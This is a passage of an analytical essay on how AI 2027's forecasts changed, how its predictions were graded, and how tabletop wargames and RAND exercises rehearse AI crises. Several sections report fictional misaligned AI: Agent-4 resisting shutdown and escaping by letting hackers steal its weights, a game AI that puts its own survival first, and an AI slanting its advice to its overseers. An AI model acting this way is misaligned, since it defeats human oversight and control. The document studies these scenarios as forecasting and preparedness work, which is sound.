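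Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when the team began the first draft in January 2024. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, so the published story was set slightly earlier than its lead author's forecast. Readers could miss this because a note before the 2027 chapters calls the progress during that year "roughly our median guess". The authors probably meant the speed of takeoff, since the same sentence gives a range of five times slower or faster, but a reader could easily think they meant the date.

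### How the dates moved

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) lists the two men's past median forecasts for when AGI would arrive. The last row of the table applies the shift of about a year and a half that the project announced in April 2026.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
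| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Lifland brought his median forecast forward by seven years while the team was writing, then pushed it back by four years in the nine months after publication. He revised it in July 2025 partly because of corrections to the model and partly because of an experiment by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR had found that experienced programmers took longer to complete tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025.

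Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model and most of their evidence, but their dates remain years apart. In an explanation from the AI Futures Project, Lifland attributes much of their disagreement about coding to intuition. He writes that Kokotajlo feels recent progress is leading to full automation of coding in 2027 or 2028, while he himself feels it will take longer. One reader told the project that if the two could not persuade each other, studying their work was unlikely to change his mind much. Another replied that the disagreement was informative, which seems right, because a single agreed date would have hidden how much the forecasts depend on judgement.

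### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the model behind the essay and forecast full coding automation about three to five years later than the old model did. It starts from METR's measure of "time horizon", the length of the software tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability, based on how long they take a skilled person. The model extends the trend in time horizon until AI can replace a company's entire coding staff. It then estimates how quickly AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, and finally how quickly AI improves itself once it no longer needs human researchers.

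With Lifland's middle estimate for every setting, the old model predicted that the superhuman coder would arrive in January 2027 if time horizons grew at an accelerating rate. The new model predicted December 2031. The project breaks down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Reason for the later date | Years added |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding | 2 |
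| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 |
| Experiments need scarce computing power as well as labour | 1 |
| Other settings changed, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 |

Only 0.6 of the five years added to the forecast came from AI's measured time horizons falling below the old model's projection. Most of the rest came from the forecasters correcting their reasoning. For example, they had unintentionally assumed that software doesn't become harder to improve as researchers use up the easy ideas, and a bug had exaggerated how much AI would help before it could code on its own. The later forecast is therefore better evidence that the first model was poor than that AI had slowed down.

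The new model also made takeoff slower. In the old one, each doubling of the speed at which AI research advances took about 0.7 times as long as the doubling before it. If the first doubling takes six months, ten of them take

6 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 19 months

In the new model's middle case, if only research taste improves, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, so ten doublings would take about 13 years. Growing computing power shortens this in the full model, which still gave a 38 percent chance to a takeoff as fast as the old model's median. The story's pace depends heavily on the ratio between successive doubling times, which nobody has been able to observe.

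Both forecasters' own estimates differed from the model's new dates. Lifland put his median for full coding automation in mid-2032, about a year and a half after the model's. He gave a 10 percent chance that it would come by mid-2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would not come until after 2085. Kokotajlo still expected basically the same events as in the essay, "just maybe taking a year or two longer". He also expected his next revision to be towards earlier dates. Normally, a forecaster who expects to revise in one direction should do so at once, unless a small likely change in that direction balances a large unlikely one in the other.

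### The coverage in January 2026

Newspapers reported the new model as a retreat. The *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the *Independent*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* ran similar stories.

In its January clarification, the AI Futures Project objected to three errors in articles about its forecast. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old most likely year with a median from the new model, which made the change look bigger than it was. They also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, though those dates came from Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by less than three years.

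The complaints are fair, but the project had made the mistakes easy to make. It acknowledged that it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first. It had also written to each publication, and the only one that replied denied that anything was wrong with its article.

### Back towards 2027

The forecasts soon moved back toward earlier dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had improved its tests, and new models continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo now thought time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half.

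He also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a steady trend, going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months, so his impression of one model may have moved the date by about that much.

In August the AI Futures Project added two other ways to date the automated coder, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In a simple version of the uplift method, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The wait is then

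5 × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. If the doubling takes 3.5 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested after an adjustment, the date is November 2027. If the current uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest plausible figure, it is spring 2030.

The AI Futures Project's full versions of the three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same person chose the settings for all three. The project conceded that its forecasters might have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Commenters on its update also doubted the revenue method, since a company can sell more AI without getting closer to AI that works without human coders.

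According to a reader in those comments, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was now November 2028, and his most likely year had moved from 2027 to 2028. Both changes can happen at once if a forecaster becomes more confident that AGI will come soon but less confident that it will come next year. The August forecasts also assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down. Earlier forecasts had been unclear about whether they assumed this, so part of the change may be due to answering a different question.

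On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced a much larger revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. The project concluded that AI was multiplying the speed of progress by 1.7, which was five months ahead of the essay's timeline.

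All the project's forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. This is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, which is a harder milestone than the automated coder. In August, even Kokotajlo had given the superhuman researcher only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters gave AGI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

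The August model also did badly in November, when its forecast proved too slow after earlier being too fast. With Kokotajlo's settings, the fastest of the group's, it had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by then. If METR is right, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible.

The new dates depend heavily on one estimate about one company. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. At 1.3, if the same share were due to AI, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible errors, though they doubted that any would change their main conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the revision but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50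 percent. He worried that some people were overreacting, and argued that anyone who had followed the companies' reports should have revised their forecasts months earlier.

### Grading the predictions for 2025

A forecast of AGI can't be scored until AGI arrives, but the essay's smaller claims can be scored sooner. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project in February 2026, estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the pace in the story. Most of the claims without numbers were on schedule.

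| Claim in the essay | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on a test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI was worth this by October |
| Rivals are 3 to 9 months behind the leader | American rivals were 0 to 2 months behind |

The 65 percent is an average of very different results. On the bug-fixing test, AI had started at 72 percent and made less than a fifth of the predicted gain, while revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. The graders averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which they didn't want to dominate the result. Averaging the predictions individually gives 75 percent. Other forecasters surveyed at the start of 2025 made similar mistakes, overestimating the score on the same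 test and underestimating AI companies' revenue by about half.

The grade for time horizons depends on which version of the prediction is used. Progress was at 104 percent of the pace of a typical path from the project's 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but only 66 percent of the pace of the curve originally shown in the essay. A critic who writes as titotal had pointed out that the curve did not represent the model. The authors agreed, apologised and later replaced the curve. They also dropped one of their arguments for accelerating time horizons, but argued that other guesses titotal had questioned were better than making no estimate.

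The authors graded their own claims, and some were easy to get right. They admit that their description of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when they published it. Other claims were too vague to be proved wrong. One reader complained that the essay describes companies as "frequently" updating their models but doesn't define the word. The authors also recorded a possible failure that they could have excused. They had expected no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, but in 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because users had prompted it.

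The project also used the grades to make a forecast. The essay's takeoff runs from the start to the end of 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after April 2025. At 65 percent of the essay's pace, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after that date, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project then pushed both dates back by about a year or less because it expected computing power to grow more slowly. Lifland and Kokotajlo later added a note to the February post saying that new data had raised the pace to about 75 percent by July. The method assumes that real events follow the story's order but more slowly, which becomes harder to defend as more of the details turn out differently.

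### The chapters on 2026

In August the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at 70 to 90 percent of the pace the essay had forecast, and compared the essay's 2026 chapters with events. The authors considered the early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by February, nine months after its release.

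The mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate. As far as the authors could tell, the Chinese government had neither merged the country's AI projects nor given overriding priority to acquiring computing power. Their estimate of China's lag was closer. They had predicted about six months and now measured about seven. Their claim that the leading American company would be secure against top criminal hackers looked too generous.

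One would expect this pattern from the way the authors wrote the essay. They could extend a trend to predict how AI would affect programming, but not to predict when China's leader would change his mind. They had to choose that date themselves, even after consulting many experts and playing many games.

AI 2027's biggest numerical error was about public opinion. A survey found that AI was still no more prominent among people's concerns than before. The forecasters' estimates of how much AI was speeding up research had also been well behind the scenario, but three months later METR reported a speed-up ahead of the scenario's. AI became more capable between August and November, but not by enough to explain the reversal, so much of it must have come from better information about what was happening inside one company.

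### What a specific story is good for

The grading was possible because AI 2027 gave specific dates and quantities. A critic could find an error in a curve, and a China specialist can explain why the Chinese government would not behave as it does in the mid-2026 chapter. Someone who writes only that AI may transform society in the coming decades gives critics nothing comparable to check. The authors invited criticism and planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

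The essay also reached people well outside the field. Nine months after publication, the *Daily Mirror*, a British tabloid, ran a story about a change in the project's dates. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026. A spreadsheet of medians would probably not have attracted this much attention, though attention doesn't show that people understood the forecast.

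Writers can use the same method to test a policy, which the project calls "scenario scrutiny". They write out, step by step, a future in which governments carry out the policy, and look for the point where the story stops being believable. If the policy is that a company must switch off a stolen model within a day, the writer has to decide things a proposal can leave out, such as who discovers the theft, whether the company admits it, what happens to hospitals that use the model, and why China would stop using its copy.

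The project did this at length in *AI 2040: Plan A*, published on July 9, 2026, and subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of". In its story, an international agreement pauses AI at about the level of the top human experts. Working on the plan also improved the forecasts. To estimate what would happen if governments limited computing power, the team had to simulate how a company trains its leading model. It then realised that its takeoff model had left out the time companies need to retrain their AI before they benefit from better algorithms. Correcting this in August lowered the team's estimate of the chance of a very fast takeoff.

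Scenario scrutiny finds gaps only if the writer is willing to let the plan fail. Plan A advocates an agreement and also scripts the Chinese government's actions. A critic could repeat the exercise with a Chinese leadership that signs the agreement and then cheats. Time is also a difficulty, because four months after publishing the plan, the project was forecasting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which would leave governments about a year to negotiate.

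### The date in the title

The main case against the essay is that readers who remembered only its title could think it had promised AGI in 2027. Headlines in January treated a later median as a broken promise. By November the coverage had reversed, and *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) ran under a headline that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Someone who followed only the headlines would have thought that the danger had receded in January and returned in November, although much of the January change came from fixes to a model and much of the November change came from a look inside Anthropic.

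The authors reply that they never claimed to be confident. The introduction describes the story as one of many possible futures, and in November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median estimates were later. This answers the charge that they deliberately misled readers, but it is a weaker answer to the charge that the format misleads, because the same introduction calls the scenario their "best guess" and readers have to work through notes and supplements to learn how uncertain it was.

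The two endings don't solve this problem, because they split only late in 2027 and both follow from the same fast takeoff. Neither shows coding automation taking until 2032. A third branch with a slower start would have shown the uncertainty about dates that Lifland already had when the essay came out, but it would also have made the story longer and less gripping, and fewer people might have finished it.

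Mowshowitz argued in November that a plan is bad if it fails when superintelligence arrives in 2027, and also bad if it works only then. *AI 2027* can help planners check whether a plan fails in the 2027 case. To check whether it also works later, they need the same events on a later date, which is easier to arrange in the tabletop exercise based on the essay than in the text. The authors have added notes explaining that their forecast has moved, but in the story China still steals Agent-2 in February 2027.

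## The AI 2027 tabletop exercise and whether a game outlasts an essay

The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise begins in April 2027, two months after China steals Agent-2 in the essay. According to the project's *About Us*, an American company has just built a superhuman coder, China has stolen the weights and runs its own copy, and AI is speeding up research on both sides. China seems to start in a stronger position than in the essay, where it steals the superhuman coder's predecessor. The exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 players. The project has run it more than 30 times, with players including congressional staff, journalists, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

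In the *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, organised by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, players represent the US government, China, the leading AI company, the press and public, and the AI itself. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when the outcome of a contested action is uncertain. The players try to build the most plausible future they can, so each does what their character would realistically do. In Intelligence Rising, a team can win by getting far enough ahead in cyber power, which gives players a motive that real officials don't have. Players who aim for realism have less reason to play to win.

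### Why the game starts in April 2027

The designers chose April 2027 because it is the last point in their scenario that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". They thought governments were unlikely to intervene in a major way before a company had automated research engineering. They also thought the race was getting closer and doubted that any AI company would soon be secure enough to keep China out. They expected major governments to consider extreme moves after that date.

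Starting the game when the players have the most to decide is a sensible use of four hours, but they can't change what happened before then. They can't prevent the theft, so a company that wants to know whether better security is worth the money needs a different game. They also can't find out whether a government might have stepped in earlier.

The start state also combines several events. Suppose the superhuman coder has a 50 percent chance of arriving by a certain date. Suppose too that the theft, the close race and the absence of major government intervention each have an 80 percent chance, given the events before them. The chance of the whole start state is then

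0.5 × 0.8³ ≈ 26 percent

The designers call April 2027 robust only compared with the later parts of their story. Players who spend an afternoon playing that scenario can easily forget that the real superhuman coder might arrive without a theft, or in a country whose government has already taken charge.

### An afternoon as the AI

Steven Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI in one run and described it in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (June 2025). About a dozen people sat around a conference table, and a member of the AI 2027 team facilitated. The people playing the president and the chief of staff sat opposite Adler, and the man on his left played the entire AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and in every round Adler's character became more capable, including at training stronger AI.

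Adler first had to roll dice to find out what his character valued. He and the AI 2027 team believe that nobody yet knows how to make AI behave as its developers want, so the first powerful AI might or might not share human values. The roll went badly for the humans. The character wasn't evil, but Adler was supposed to put its survival ahead of doing what was right for humanity if the two conflicted.

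Rolling dice for the AI's values keeps Adler's own worries about AI from deciding them. The share of runs in which the AI is misaligned depends instead on the odds the designers gave each result. In the project's reported runs, the AI sometimes follows human intentions and sometimes doesn't, but this isn't evidence of how often real AI would follow them.

The human players' reactions are more informative. The designers could check whether the president trusted the AI as much in runs where the dice made it dangerous as in runs where the dice made it safe. If so, the players could not tell the difference, at least when another person was playing the AI.

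Adler acknowledged that his plans as the AI player were probably worse than a real superintelligence's. The humans in the game therefore face an easier opponent than the humans in the essay. If they keep control, this is weak evidence that real people would. A facilitator can make up for the AI player's limits by ruling that a mediocre plan succeeds because a superintelligence would have found a better one, but then the facilitator's beliefs decide the result.

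The same limit affects what the designers learn. A reader of the essay suggested ways its misaligned AI could have kept the company from slowing down, such as slanting its advice to the people who wanted to go faster. A member of the AI 2027 team found these strategies plausible, but replied that nothing like them had happened in the team's wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. Schelling valued games because an opponent will make moves that a lone analyst would never list, but such moves are most difficult to get when the opponent is supposed to be cleverer than everyone playing.

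### The pace comes from the essay

In the exercise, AI improves at the pace forecast in the essay. Because that pace is an input, the runs can't test whether takeoff will be that fast. The project reports that most runs end with superintelligence. In the essay, AI surpasses people at everything by the end of 2027, only three rounds after April if each round covers three months. Unless the players stop it, superintelligence will arrive well before the session ends.

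The pace also determines how many decisions the players get to make. *AI 2027* allows for progress during 2027 to be about five times slower or faster than in the story. At the story's pace, a year of progress takes four three-month rounds. At a fifth of that pace, the same progress would take 20 rounds, or ten hours of play at 30 minutes a round. At five times the pace, it would take less than two and a half months, which is less than one round.

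Suppose the president's player spends one round finding out what the AI can do, another consulting Beijing and a third acting. That is quick at the slow pace, but at the fast pace even a good player would act too late. The project says governments in the game are sometimes "asleep at the wheel" and cede power to the leading company. With more rounds, some of the same players might have acted in time. The designers could test this by running the game at two speeds with similar players. This would show how much the speed of takeoff affects what governments manage to do, though not which speed to expect.

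The project reported its other results without counts. Every run had cyberattacks, which is unsurprising because the game opens just after a theft. China invaded Taiwan in some runs, and a few ended in a third world war. If "a few" means three runs out of 30, and the runs were independent, the rate of world war in this game could plausibly be between 2 and 27 percent.

The game and the essay are also too closely connected to confirm each other. AI 2027 draws on lessons from about 25 exercises. Players now begin in the essay's world, and hosts recommend that they read it first, so a run may end much as the essay does simply because the players remember the ending.

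### What a slip changes

The case for games looks stronger when forecasters push back their predicted dates. If writers set an essay's events in 2027 and later come to expect them in 2029, they can correct it only by reworking every event that depended on the date. A game's facilitator can write a new date on the briefing sheet and play again. On this argument, a game should remain useful for longer than a fixed text because people can keep adjusting it.

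The essay's history supports the claim that essays are hard to update. When Kokotajlo's median forecast moved to 2028 before publication, the team left the story in 2027, partly because the date "would be annoying to change", as Astral Codex Ten explained. The game did get a new date, and the Montréal session begins in January 2028, when an American company has built an AI that works like a remote employee. It codes as well as the company's best engineers and matches human experts on a growing range of other tasks.

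Whether the new date makes the old lessons valid again is another matter. The chance of an outcome is a sum over the dates at which the start state might arrive:

P(O) = Σ P(S_d) × P(O | S_d)

Here O is the outcome, such as the US government taking over the leading AI company, and S_d means that the start state arrives in year d. For each year, the formula multiplies the chance that the start state arrives by the chance of a takeover given that start. (A takeover without the start state would need a separate term.) A slip changes the first factor. Players explore only the second factor, because the game begins after the start state has arrived.

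The table uses invented numbers for a slip of about a year.

| Start state arrives in | Chance before the slip | Chance after the slip | Chance of a takeover from that start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 2028 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2029 | 20% | 60% | 10% |

The slip lowers the overall chance of a takeover from 31 percent to 19 percent, although nobody has changed their mind about what would happen from any particular starting point. A sponsor who had played only the 2027 game would have learned about the 40 percent in the first row, which is now the row least likely to apply.

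If the chance of a takeover were 30 percent in every row, the total would stay at 30 percent when the date slipped from 2027 to 2029, and what players learned from the 2027 game would still apply. But the essay would last too, since readers could change 2027 to 2029 without making the story less believable. If the rows differ, both the essay and the game need revising. The game's advantage is therefore that people can revise it more easily.

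### Whether 2030 would be like 2027

The AI Futures Project, which published the essay, argues that the course of a later scenario depends more on the speed of takeoff than on the timeline. That scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), is about 6,000 words long and changes two things in the original story. OpenBrain now has two American rivals only a month behind it, and its misaligned AI, Agent-4, resists being shut down. The events still take place in 2027, but the introduction states that many of the dynamics would unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035.

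Parts of the plot fit this claim well because they involve motives that don't depend on the year. A company with a one-month lead has a reason to neglect safety. An AI that expects its developers to shut it down has a reason to get a copy of itself outside their control, and in the story Agent-4 does so by letting Chinese hackers steal it.

Other parts of the AI 2027 scenario depend on circumstances that could change. After Agent-4 escapes, it puts its weights on the internet and offers to help dozens of governments, which are tempted because only the United States and China have a good alternative. By 2035 several other countries might have one. The American president uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to a competitor, but another president might not. China's leading company starts more than six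 months behind, and that gap could grow, or it could disappear as China learns to make better chips.

The claim also assumes that the date and the speed of takeoff can vary separately. If AI arrives late because research is harder than expected, takeoff would probably be slower too. But by a later date there might also be far more chips available to run it, which could make takeoff faster. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its forecasting model in December 2025, the forecast date moved later and the forecast takeoff became slower. So even if the story depends mostly on takeoff, a delay can still change it.

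The project claims only that "many" of the dynamics would be similar. This seems right for what happens inside a company but is less convincing for governments. A game about a safety team that finds evidence against its own model should stay relevant longer than one about a president and a general secretary.

### The election in round seven

The American election of November 2028 shows how much a new start date can change. The table gives the round in which the election would fall if every round lasted three months.

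| Game starts in | Election, November 2028 | New president takes office, January 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | Round 7 | Round 8 |
| January 2028 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
| July 2028 | Round 2 | Round 3 |

A four-hour session fits eight 30-minute rounds only if there is no briefing or debrief. Six is more realistic, and six rounds from April 2027 end in September 2028. The same president is in office throughout that game, because it ends before the November 2028 election.

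If the game starts in July 2028, the president has two rounds left in office and cannot run again. The player representing China might put off a deal until round three to see who will have to keep it, and the AI company might stall for the same reason. A new administration would soon inherit any treaty signed in round one, and in Intelligence Rising a change of president usually upset earlier agreements. Even with the same AI, stolen weights and rules as in the 2027 game, the players could have good reasons to act differently.

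A facilitator might well have chosen to start the game in July 2028, because in April 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was mid-2028. In November the project moved its forecasts earlier again, so the facilitator would have had to move the start earlier too.

Changing the length of a turn can have a similar effect. In *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)*, the organiser Parzival planned a Munich session with ten-minute turns of one month each, starting in May 2027. Simulated time passes at the same rate as in a game with 30-minute rounds of three months, but players commit themselves three times as often, so China can answer an American move after one month instead of three. The election would come in turn 19, after three hours of play. The Munich players could also choose to be Elon Musk, Sam Altman or the *New York Times*. Anyone combining results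 from different cities would first have to find out which version of the game each city had played.

Changing the game's dates also requires research. "AI 2027" draws on months of work on what the world might look like in April 2027, including how many chips China has and how far each company has got. A facilitator who moves the game to July 2028 has to redo some of this work or make up answers when players ask.

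A game's starting conditions can become outdated even if its start date doesn't change. In the essay, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind. By early 2026, the AI Futures Project saw several companies competing for the lead, which is why its later scenario added two close rivals. A facilitator who keeps the April 2027 start and the original companies is using a starting situation that the designers no longer expect.

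### Chickens in 2029

A game that begins in 2029 is set after the 2028 US presidential election, so its designers have to choose the winner. Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings, did this when it adapted the AI 2027 exercise to ask what fast AI progress would mean for animals. It ran the original once unchanged to learn how it worked, then wrote and ran a new scenario, which it revised for a session in Warsaw in September 2025. Nineteen leaders of the animal movement played four rounds in three hours. The game opened in January 2029 with a Vance administration in Washington. China was introducing Golden Wing, an AI system for farming caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa.

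In the first round the US government banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, and the ban blocked the industry there for the rest of the game. Campaigns against Golden Wing in Africa had little effect on consumers, who wanted cheap chicken. Some groups lost their tax-exempt status. AI company employees who had become extremely rich gave the movement hundreds of millions of dollars, and one frustrated donor tried to assassinate the president. A pause in AI development collapsed. By the last turn China was stockpiling food, and a world war seemed close.

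In one episode of the game, vegan employees at a large AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming, and at first they succeeded. Then American companies developed AGI, the employees became replaceable, and the government ordered the company to fire them. The lesson is that a strike by AI workers has to come before AI can do their jobs. This would be useful to advocates in any year because it depends on the order of events. The game's ban on cultivated meat depends much more on who is president, so a different election result could easily change it.

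Sentient Futures reports that all its runs ended in escalation between the United States and China, and one player found it striking that both versions of the animal game ended the same way. These endings are weak evidence that the dynamics are similar at different dates. Although the designers had moved the game by almost two years and changed its subject, they had kept much of the AI 2027 exercise and taken early advice from the AI Futures Project. Players who expect a race between two superpowers will also tend to play one. There were also few runs. Even if only 37 percent of such games ended in escalation, three in a row would do so about one time in twenty.

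The organisers call their starting forecast amateur and write that the game was only as good as the players' ability to understand their characters. If they ran it again, they would make players spend more of their actions on animals and fewer on the AI race. They published their materials, so another group could start the game under a different president and see whether the ban on cultivated meat recurs.

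The Warsaw game is good evidence that people can adapt a wargame quickly. An outside organisation turned an exercise about superintelligence into one about chicken farming, and some of its players left doubting their strategies. One concluded that the movement should stop relying on what had worked over the past ten years. Adapting the essay would have been much harder, because a new author would have had to decide what every government, company and campaigner did.

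### What a game costs

Wargames reach few people. At 14 players a session, 30 runs of the AI 2027 exercise have room for 420 people. Reaching a million would take more than 71,000 sessions. The AI Futures Project therefore looked for a developer to build an online version. The project hoped that millions of people would eventually play it, according to *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* (2025). Language models could control the other characters, so the game wouldn't need a facilitator. The project doesn't appear to have released such a game. Contrary Research offers a web game set in a world inspired by the essay, in which five teams submit their decisions and an AI game master narrates the results without using dice.

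The exercise's rules are also hard to find. People who want to run it have to fill in a form. One developer interested in the online version asked how the game works and complained that the website had "precious little mechanical information". Without the rules, an outsider can't check the odds on the dice that set the AI's values, or how a facilitator decides whether a cyberattack succeeds. A misleading dice table could therefore go unnoticed for 30 runs, whereas a critic of the essay could find a misleading curve because the authors had published it.

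Published rules wouldn't help much if the facilitator improvised most of the rulings. In 2026 about 40 people in Berkeley tested The Endgame, a game by D. Scott Phoenix in which they played AI companies, governments, investors, the public and the AI over three rounds. According to a game designer who attended, the rules didn't limit what a team could do in a turn. A company could declare the release of a new model, and China could declare a cyberattack, as long as the facilitator allowed it.

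The three people playing the public complained for two rounds and then launched some kind of coup against the US government. The game never resolved the coup. Some players weren't sure whether the team called "The AI" was a superintelligence or a group of people misusing powerful models. The designer wanted the next version to limit each team's computing power, talent and money. Such limits would make runs easier to compare but would also build in more of the designer's assumptions, as they did in Intelligence Rising.

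Phoenix was due to present The Endgame to AI executives at a conference that week and, by the same account, would never run it again. When a forecast's dates slip, a game that nobody plans to rerun is no easier to update than an essay and much harder to look up.

A player who had tried both games thought they had "maybe" learned about as much from an hour and a half of The Endgame as from more than six hours of the AI Futures Project's game. This is one person's impression, and having played the longer game may have helped them follow the shorter one, but it is a reason to doubt that longer games teach more. The Endgame took 60 person-hours (40 people for an hour and a half) and the longer game took 56 (14 people for four hours), so The Endgame let nearly three times as many people play in about the same total time. If the aim is to make officials think about AI takeoff for the first time,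 the short game may be the better choice. It is less suitable for comparing start dates, because three loosely refereed rounds leave so much to chance and to the game master.

### Essays, models and forecasts that people can also adjust

Essays can be adjusted too, but a large one takes a long time to write. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI 2040* that their second big scenario had taken most of their team's time for a year, and they hesitated to start a third because "these megaprojects take so much time". A concrete scenario also needs a concrete timeline, so *AI 2040* has the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race.

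Shorter essays are easier to vary. The scenario with two close rivals kept the original's dates so that readers could see the effects of its changes. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) wants many more such scenarios. Some would describe competing policies, such as an indefinite halt to frontier AI or an international limit on AI chips, while others would alter a single assumption in the project's own plan. The collection could cover several start dates, and readers could criticize every step.

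The same few people would still make all the moves. One reader of *AI 2040* told Kokotajlo and colleagues that the scenario had overlooked the obvious possibility that the US government might simply take over the AI companies. The reader thought politicians would compete to offer the simplest answer to a frightened public. In a game, whoever plays the president can try a takeover in the first round, and whoever plays the company has to respond.

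A forecasting model handles a delay in the predicted date better than a game or an essay does. With the AI Futures Model, anyone can change an assumption and get a new distribution of dates. A model can also represent the speed of takeoff, which the exercise assumes, but it can't show whether a president would trust the AI company's chief executive.

Facilitators could use models for some of their rulings. If the players agree to cut the computing power used for AI research to a tenth, the facilitator has to decide how much this slows takeoff. Larsen reports a best guess of a sixfold slowdown, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. Progress that used to take one round would then take six, the rest of the session. With the published range, a second facilitator could rule the same way, and the players could ask how the game would have gone with a slowdown of only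 3.5 times.

Conditional forecasts estimate the second factor directly. A sponsor could ask forecasters how likely the US government is to take control of any AI company within 180 days of an American company announcing that AI has replaced its programmers. The sponsor would ask this once for an announcement before July 2027 and once for an announcement between July 2028 and June 2029. If the forecasters answer 40 percent and 15 percent, they think the date matters a great deal, and the sponsor knows that one game won't cover both dates. This takes an hour and needs no facilitator. But forecasters can only answer the questions they receive, and in Green's experiments people who predicted decisions from a description did much worse than people who acted out the situation.

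A sponsor could combine games and forecasts by playing first, to find out which decisions matter, and then asking forecasters about those decisions at several dates. Comparing dates with games alone would take many hours of play. Suppose the sponsor runs the game 15 times with an April 2027 start and 15 times with a July 2028 start, using similar players. With so few runs, luck could produce a difference of up to about 36 percentage points in how often the government takes over a company. Those 30 runs would take 120 hours, as much as the AI Futures Project's first 30 runs took, and the sponsor could still miss a change from 40 percent to 10.

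Forecasters can answer for as many dates as the sponsor likes, but the superhuman coder can first arrive on at most one of them, so only that row of the table can be checked against what happens.

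## Crisis rehearsals by officials and AI companies

RAND's Day After AGI exercises test whether a government is ready for an AI crisis, without predicting when the crisis will come. They last two hours and need no preparation, so RAND can repeat them with many different groups. Rich Girven, who helps run the project, said that by October 2025 RAND had run 52 of them across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now gives the total only as "hundreds".

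### A two-hour committee meeting

Between 10 and 16 players usually act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis. The facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) calls this "light roleplay", because players represent a department's interests but don't have to imitate anyone who has led it.

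An expert briefs the players, who then discuss what the crisis means, consider options from their fictional staffs, and recommend one to the president. In the second turn the crisis usually gets worse and the committee meets again. The facilitator then asks the players what they now think of their first response. Some groups also work out what the government could have done beforehand.

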